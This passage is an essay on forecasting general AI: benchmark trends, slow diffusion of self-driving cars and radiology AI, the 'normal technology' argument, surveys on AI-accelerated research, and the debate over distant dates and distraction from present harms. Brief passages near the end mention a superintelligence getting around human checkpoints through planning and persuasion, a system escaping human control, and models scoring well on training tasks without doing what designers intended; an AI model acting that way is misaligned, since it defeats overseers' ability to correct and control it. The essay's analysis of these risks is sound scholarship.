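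The reason may be that a person can predict next year's benchmark score mostly from the recent trend and whether it is changing. To predict when general AI will arrive, they also need to know which abilities are still missing and whether AI research will speed up once machines do most of it. Lifland and Erdil can look at the same benchmark trend and still give dates many years apart because they disagree about whether research will speed up in this way.

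Short-term forecasts can still expose mistakes in longer-term ones. The 2023 survey put machines that can do every task at 2047. Researchers asked a year later expected AI to solve a Millennium-level problem in about 2054. Solving such a problem is one of those tasks, so the harder event was given the earlier date. After the proofs of 2026, anyone whose date for general AI depended on mathematics being decades away has a reason to move that date earlier.

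How far to bring the forecast date forward depends on the definition. The institute's test leaves out physical work, so AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics and programming is directly relevant, and someone could reasonably think 2050 is too late. HLMI and FAOL also require machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry and wiring houses, where progress has been slower than researchers expected. Progress in mathematics and programming brings those dates closer only if AI can also speed up robotics.

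## Why an ability and its everyday use arrive on different dates

A forecaster can be right about when a machine will be able to do a job and still be wrong by decades about when machines will do most of it. Forecasters often confuse four dates: when a system first does a task in a test; when it does the task reliably, even on wet roads or with blurred scans; when a company starts selling it; and when, if ever, it does most of the relevant work. The order can vary, because companies often sell products that are not yet reliable. Economists call the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily life "diffusion".

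The gap between an ability and its everyday use can be long even for specialist AI, which was expected to be the more predictable kind. Self-driving cars and radiology attracted some of the boldest forecasts of the 2010s, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Self-driving cars

In 2007, six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course through mock city traffic in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

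Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. By September 2026 its service covered 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo says little about its fleet size, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens in Denver. A driverless service can therefore be available in a city but have very little effect on how people there travel.

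The best figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier. But Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9 per cent of the miles they drove in the state between July and September, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas.

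Reliability also did not arrive all at once. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. The service is good enough to sell, but it still depends on remote staff, who helped a car about 4 times per 100 rides in the third quarter. Collisions fell that quarter to 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however minor.

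Waymo's passengers travelled about 17 million miles in California that quarter, nineteen years after the DARPA contest. People drive more than 300 billion miles a year on the state's roads, so Waymo's share was less than one mile in 4,000.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended this autumn.

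In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its program, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on a set of chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic, which used more than 250 AI models in its radiology department, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to the New York Times.

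Mousa gives several reasons. Programs are often less accurate in hospitals that didn't supply their training images, and most detect only a few conditions. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept scans that no doctor has read. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and talking to patients. A 2012 study found that they spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images.

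That last figure matters most for jobs. If AI took over all the interpreting and the other work per scan stayed the same, a department could handle about 56 per cent more scans with the same staff. It would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than that, and demand has been growing.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 when he said people should stop training radiologists. He said he had meant image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but he had used a date for one task to advise people about a whole occupation. Someone who followed his advice would have missed a decade of shortages and rising pay.

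### The argument of *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

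One explanation for the gap is that AI reaches everyday use in four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change so that people can use them well. The benefits of AI and most of its harms come from its use, so the slowest of these steps limits how soon the economic effects appear.

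Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many of the limits that slow everyday use are outside the AI system, so a better system does not remove them. Air traffic control in the United States still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although its drawbacks are obvious and better equipment exists. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, which leaves the bottleneck in place. In law, for example, AI may just let both sides produce more documents.

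The remaining premise is that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Electricity is the usual example. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first used electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little by itself. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

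Someone can accept all this and still expect general AI next year. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not have made anyone less sceptical. The mathematical proofs of 2026 therefore do not refute their theory, which has to be judged by what happens after AI systems leave the laboratory.

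Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like it did in 2025, which people will soon be able to check. They would not describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices will matter too much. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* gives them some support. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded.

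### Whether chatbots have spread unusually fast

One reply is that AI is already spreading faster than older technologies did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A company can release a new model to everyone at once over the internet, and nobody has to rewire a building first. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption by learning how an office works and adapting to it, which an electric motor could not do in a factory.

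Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a product can be available to hundreds of millions of people who hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

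They also object to the popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with those of other services. Facebook and Instagram are of little use until a user's friends join, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work.

These are good objections to the chart, but thinking models are an awkward example of slow adoption. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT began choosing the type of model for the user, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note. A badly designed menu was partly responsible for what had looked like a slow change in human habits, and one update fixed it. A software update will not remove other barriers, such as a hospital's legal liability.

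Their view of ChatGPT's growth is also out of date. They wrote that the curve had "evidently bent sharply to the right" after the first 100 million users. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel, in a November 2026 talk published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, says people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026), who works in AI, reaches a similar conclusion. After a few weeks away from work, he found that AI hardly touched the lives of people around him, beyond amusing pictures and somewhat better searches. He thinks the revolution is less than five years old and could take a century. His evidence is anecdotal, but his view shows that some people with no doubts about the technology still defend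 the old hundred-year horizon.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A stronger reply is that the most important use of AI may not need to spread at all. If AI can do AI research, the company that built it can use it at once, without getting a regulator's approval or persuading customers. Several years' progress could then happen inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy looked much the same. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of the progress.

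In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute explored this in a small pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of forecasting AI, several of whom were also machine-learning researchers. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress would then be three times as fast.

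| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

When the superforecasters assumed that AI could do the research, their forecasts nearly matched the experts'. Both groups thought they would learn little from seeing AI succeed at day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

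The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to impede such changes, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

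With eighteen people, a median can move a long way if one or two change their minds, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The survey is more useful for locating the disagreement than for its percentages. METR has since estimated that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. This is less than a threefold acceleration and covers only one company, but it makes the experts' 20 per cent look more reasonable than the superforecasters' 8.

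Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position on this point. In 2025 they described self-improving AI as hypothetical and thought the field was nowhere near it. They held that their theory would survive it, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan now defends the theory "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improving AI as the example. He still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

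AI will probably change work well after it becomes capable of doing so, since hospitals and courts would still have to adopt even an AI that can design its successor. But some effects don't require wide adoption. A single group could use AI for a serious cyberattack long before most firms had changed how they work. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that safety and security measures should be based on what AI can do, while labour policy can wait for more evidence of economic effects.

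### Hours, output and jobs

Working hours are a better measure of diffusion than the number of users, in which a person who asks one question a week counts as much as one who uses AI all day. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. A follow-up by Alexander Bick and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 5.7 per cent a year later.

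If AI makes people a quarter more productive while they are using it, using it for 5.7 per cent of working hours would raise output by roughly 1.4 per cent. Spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is about half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in growth.

Official productivity figures are consistent with a delay between ability and everyday use. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That is close to the average since the 1940s and gives no sign that the economy is being transformed, though it does not rule this out. Firms that adopt a new technology often spend heavily on training and reorganisation at first, which holds down measured productivity before the benefits appear. Economists call this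 the productivity J-curve, and both sides would expect slow early growth.

Research on individual tasks is no more decisive, and much of it concerns old models. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

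Employment data offer the best evidence that a larger change has begun. In *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), Axios reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and gives AI as a possible cause.

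That pattern would fit managers using AI to avoid filling vacancies. But the fall began five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any firm had reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology are more likely explanations for the first part of the fall. AI could well account for more of it since then, and if so, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades will start to look too long for office work.

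### How much of the long horizon is left

Driverless cars illustrate how long a technology can take to spread after it works. The distance Waymo's passengers travel would have to grow to more than 2,000 times its current level to make up half of all driving in California. That would take about 19 years at 50 per cent growth a year, or 11 years if the distance doubled every year. Rival companies could shorten this, but growth usually slows as a technology spreads, and Waymo must still win over regulators and people who already own a car.

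By that arithmetic, self-driving technology, which first worked in a test in 2007, might start doing most of the driving in California some time between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s. Many forecasters expect general AI well before then. For driving, this may reverse the old expectation that specialist AI would come long before general AI.

Several decades is therefore still a reasonable forecast for when machines will do most of the work in fields that depend on vehicles and buildings, or on a professional who is legally responsible for the result. It is much less reasonable for work that people do entirely on computers, because a company can deploy a better model in a day, and programmers and AI researchers have already changed how they work within a few years. Slow adoption does not delay the date when general AI first exists, so even if AI does take fifty years to transform the economy,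 that is not a reason to expect general AI to take as long.

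## Does a distant date make general AI a low priority now?

Before ChatGPT, many AI researchers thought general AI was so far off that people should leave it alone and work on the AI they already had. Their reasoning had three premises and a conclusion:

1. General AI is decades away.
2. People can do little useful about it until they know what form it will take.
3. Attention to it comes at the expense of present harms, such as job loss and biased decisions.
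4. Effort should therefore go to specialist AI.

A distant date alone doesn't make general AI a low priority now. If people could usefully prepare for it today, a distant date would give them more time to do it well. And if attention to general AI took no attention away from present harms, ignoring it would gain little. Anyone who argues that general AI is a low priority has to defend three premises: that it is distant, that people can't usefully prepare for it yet, and that attention to it comes at the expense of present harms.

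### Ng's Mars comparison and Etzioni's survey

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the argument in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had already built AI systems at Google. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. People might one day die of pollution there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

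Ng argued that human-level AI was distant because translation programs trained on more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime still translated far worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. That inference looks weaker now because language models translate well, though they too are trained on vastly more text than any person reads. A machine can therefore learn inefficiently and still become good at translation.

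Ng also wrote, in a Quora answer republished by HuffPost, that fears of killer AI were already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom." He thought job displacement was the more serious problem, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash it. Still, according to Fortune (2016), he told a conference in March 2016 that he did not object to committees on killer AI but did not want to sit on one.

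Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the first premise with a survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the main American association for AI research sent one question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf, asking when "we" would achieve superintelligence. The question used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

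### A case for concern that never needed an early date

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni's survey had no question about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so by Etzioni's reasoning he was not worried about AI, although he is one of the best-known people who are.

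Etzioni criticized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), saying it relied on surveys of when experts expected human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. Bostrom even thought the surveyed experts gave too little probability to late dates. He argued that a machine more intelligent than the people who set its goals could do great and irreversible harm, and that making it safe might take a long time. A person can believe this and still not expect superintelligence until 2090. Dafoe and Russell noted that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change, since its worst effects were more than 25 years away.

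Two other advocates of early work held the same combination of views. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), they wrote that they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted research to start because they thought a good outcome would take several decades of work.

In a reply printed under Dafoe and Russell's article, Etzioni defended his survey as unique data but did not explain why a date more than 25 years away would make a risk unimportant. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) concluded that the two sides disagreed less about dates than about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

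In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Someone who dismisses a risk to everyone alive therefore has to be extremely sure it won't happen, and an expected date of 2050 or 2060 for general AI doesn't justify that certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median forecast of 2050, yet its answers still imply roughly a one-in-six chance of general AI within ten years.

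One objection is that this rule would let anyone with a frightening enough story demand attention, however unlikely the story, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the problem does not arise here because the probabilities that leading AI scientists give for disaster are far from tiny. His reply depends on those estimates, which rest on judgement. But a critic who rejects them needs a reason to think the true probability is close to zero, and a distant date alone is not such a reason.

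### What remains of the argument from distance

As of December 2026, many forecasters no longer accept that general AI is decades away. A forecaster whose median date is 2030 cannot call general AI a low priority because it is distant, while one whose median is 2050 can still say "probably decades" but has to add that it could easily come much sooner.

Etzioni later proposed waiting for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his list included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. He thought a machine passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning.

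This is a better position than dismissing general AI because of its date, since Etzioni specifies what evidence should change people's minds. Waymo's driverless taxis and GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test now provide some of that evidence, though Etzioni might reasonably answer that a few thousand taxis and a short chat are not what he had in mind. The larger problem is that AI has gained abilities in an order few people expected. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when most cities still had no driverless taxis, so driverless cars may be the wrong warning sign to wait for.

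Some sceptics worry little about the date because they expect people to have many chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people should not build one. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips until someone had automated the whole economy.

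Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints after superintelligence are unreliable, because a machine better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them. That leaves the checkpoints before superintelligence, where people can stop only if they have already decided what would make them stop and who has the power to enforce that decision. This is a reason to start work early.

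Another argument for concentrating on familiar problems does not depend on dates. On this view, AI becomes dangerous through human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation. Societies already have reasons to correct these, and doing so would also deal with most of the danger from general AI. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this is true of many serious risks but doubt that it covers all of them. They also point out that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

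### Whether anyone can prepare for something so undefined

Russell's best-known answer to Ng is a comparison with an asteroid. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he asks what people would do if astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069. They wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because they couldn't know in advance how long it would take. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

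Russell also thinks Ng's comparison misdescribes the situation, because companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He suggests that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe. TIME recounts another of his examples, in which aliens email humanity to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply. Russell wrote in Scientific American that there were ["probably decades"] in which to plan, so he was not predicting an early arrival.

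Even if the median date for general AI is distant, delaying preparation by ten years raises the chance that general AI arrives before the preparation is finished. Suppose that preparing properly takes twenty years. If the work starts now, it ends in 2046, and the overall figures from the institute's panel imply a 33 per cent chance that general AI comes first. If it starts in 2036, the chance rises to 48 per cent. The twenty-year figure is made up, but any long preparation gives a similar result.

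Some preparations do take that long. Universities have to train people before anyone can hire them, and governments take years to negotiate treaties. Toby Ord recalls in his Forethought essay that when he met Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. If everyone had waited for ChatGPT, very few of those people would have been ready.

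Russell's asteroid comparison shows that a distant date alone is a bad reason to wait, but the comparison doesn't refute Ng's claim that there was nothing productive to do. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and mass, so engineers could start designing something to push it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how general AI would work.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that people cannot easily foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to change. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* applies it to AI. Work on existing systems tends to come after they have done damage. For example, researchers took up bias and privacy in earnest only after highly publicised failures, such as racial bias in the programs that American courts use to rate offenders. Work on human-level AI was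 too abstract to give much guidance on what to build or forbid.

The Cambridge article recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when people can already see the trends but have not yet built everything around the technology. It offers this range as a middle course between present systems and general AI. Many forecasters now expect general AI in that range, so the advice has become a reason to work on general AI.

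### The case that early work was wasted

Some evidence does support Ng's premise. Much early writing on AI safety assumed a machine that pursues a fixed objective written down by its makers, which Russell still called the "standard model" of AI in 2019. The characteristic worry was that such a machine would carry out its instructions literally, with disastrous results, because nobody can write down everything people care about. The standard illustration was King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he could not eat.

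Years of thought about how to state human values exactly may have gone into a problem that later systems partly avoided. Companies train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, and it learns a good deal about what people usually mean. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cheap dinner recipe doesn't have to specify that the ingredients should be edible. A sceptic can add that the people who best understand how to control a technology are usually those who have built it, so the quickest way to solve the problem was to make progress with AI.

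Early warnings about powerful AI may also have sped up its development. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they started their companies partly to develop it safely, and the companies then raced each other to build it. This is the most serious objection to the early work, because it means the work could have done more harm than good. The objection is hard to test because Google and others were also developing language models, and nobody knows how quickly they would have moved without the competition.

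The best example of early safety research that mattered is a training method that directly addressed the problem of stating objectives. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that a system could learn a task without a written objective if people repeatedly chose the better of two attempts. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

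This example partly supports Ng. The researchers tested their method on systems they already had, video games and simulated robots. The method also made chatbots easier to sell. The example suggests that early technical work was most useful when it dealt with real systems, while work on people and institutions depended much less on knowing what form general AI would take. The Midas worry also remains, because companies still train language models to score well on tasks, and a model can score well without doing what the designers wanted.

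### The claim of distraction

The third premise became the most prominent after ChatGPT. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June *Nature*'s editors replied in an editorial, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price quotes their judgement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

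*Nature*'s editors mainly objected that portraying AI as all-powerful encouraged countries to race for it and investors to fund it, weakened the case for regulation, and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Others made related points that summer. The researcher Timnit Gebru questioned why people who were investing heavily in AI had begun warning about it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argued that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people AI is harming today.

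Few critics explained how the distraction would happen, but Richards and three colleagues did in the magazine *Noema*. They wrote that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a dramatic subject can crowd out others even if everyone agrees that all of them matter.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

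Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

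The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
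| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

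If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm would have fallen. Six of the seven rose, but only one rose significantly. The seventh, how much immediate harms would matter, fell by 0.42 points, which just missed significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the drop disappeared in its larger sample. That experiment's p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3 points, so a small distracting effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

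People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took "existential" literally, since existential harm would affect everyone alive. Some may have been rating how worried they felt instead of how large the impact would be.

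The experiments offer limited evidence on the wider dispute. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas critics worry about months of coverage. Participants could also give high ratings to everything, while legislators with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to the ones they already face. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

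### Evidence from laws and grants

For institutions, the main evidence is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance. After several months of headlines about extinction, President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' view better, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Grunewald replied that an international summit naturally focuses on global problems, as climate summits do.

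Organisations that work on present harms did not appear to lose money either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ten American philanthropies then announced more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI. When Google searches about extinction rose, searches for most topics and people connected with present harms stayed level or rose too, though searches about copyright fell slightly relative to what general interest in AI would predict.

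This evidence covers less than a year, and foundations often decide on grants many months ahead. It also doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, so funding for present harms might have grown even faster without them. Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak by itself. Together, the pieces make a dramatic loss of attention implausible but cannot rule out a moderate one.

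Swoboda and colleagues examine the critics' causal claims and find little support for them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives signed the extinction statement, but so did many academics with no commercial stake. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, is at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, so the paper is not a disinterested assessment of the distraction claim. Its discussion of investment also starts with ChatGPT, so it omits the earlier role of safety concerns in the founding of AI companies.

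Even so, Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. In their example, removing biased and abusive text from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing about a system that escapes human control. A company with a fixed safety budget would have to choose which problem to address. Researchers would have to track particular budgets and legislative timetables over several years to find out how often this happens.

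Whether a trade-off is bad also depends on the size of the risks. If the chance of a catastrophe from general AI is negligible, any attention to it is wasted, even attention that would otherwise have gone to something frivolous. A substantial chance could justify moving some effort away from present harms. Grunewald concluded that the two sides would do better to argue about the risks directly.

### Turning the argument round

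Short timelines have made the opposite argument tempting:

1. General AI is only a few years away.
2. What people do about it before then matters far more than anything they could do about present harms.
3. Time spent on present harms comes at the expense of that work.
4. Present harms should therefore wait.

Prunkl and Whittlestone observed in 2020 that some researchers thought the problems of advanced AI were much bigger than any near-term concern. That view is easier to hold when advanced AI seems close.

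The date is less certain than this argument requires. In early 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo put about a quarter of the probability on 2037 or later. If a regulator stopped investigating biased lending in 2026 and general AI came in 2045, borrowers would have gone without protection for nineteen years. Someone unsure of the date can reasonably put extra effort into preparing for an early arrival, because people are least prepared for it, while continuing other work.

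The importance of general AI is easier to defend. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than almost anyone would attribute to biased software. But a person deciding what to do needs to know how much their own effort would reduce the danger, and a short timeline can either raise or lower that amount. A twenty-year research programme is little help if general AI arrives in three years. On Kokotajlo's figures, such a programme would probably finish too late even if it started tomorrow. Other work, such as testing the systems that companies are about to release, becomes more valuable when time is short, and relatively few people know how to do it. So the premise holds for some kinds of work and some people, such as a specialist in AI security, who may well do the most good by dropping everything else.

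The claim that attention to present harms takes effort away from general AI is the distraction claim in reverse. If reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias, there is no obvious reason to expect reading about bias to make them care less about extinction, though Hoes and Gilardi did not report a test of that. People also can't easily switch between the two kinds of work. An employment lawyer who stops challenging unfair hiring software does not gain the skills to find hidden flaws in a language model. The conflict is real mainly for people who control resources that could go to either, such as a minister's time or a foundation's budget.

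Some work addresses both near-term and long-term risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how systems well short of general AI could worsen other threats to humanity. Price cites the related point that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. A government that has never made an AI company open its systems to inspection will find it harder to start when the systems are far more powerful. For similar reasons, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and lesser ones.

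The overlap is only partial, as the example of cleaning training data shows. Most of these connections are plausible but unmeasured. They weaken the case for setting present harms aside but would not persuade someone certain of the date and of their own ability to help.

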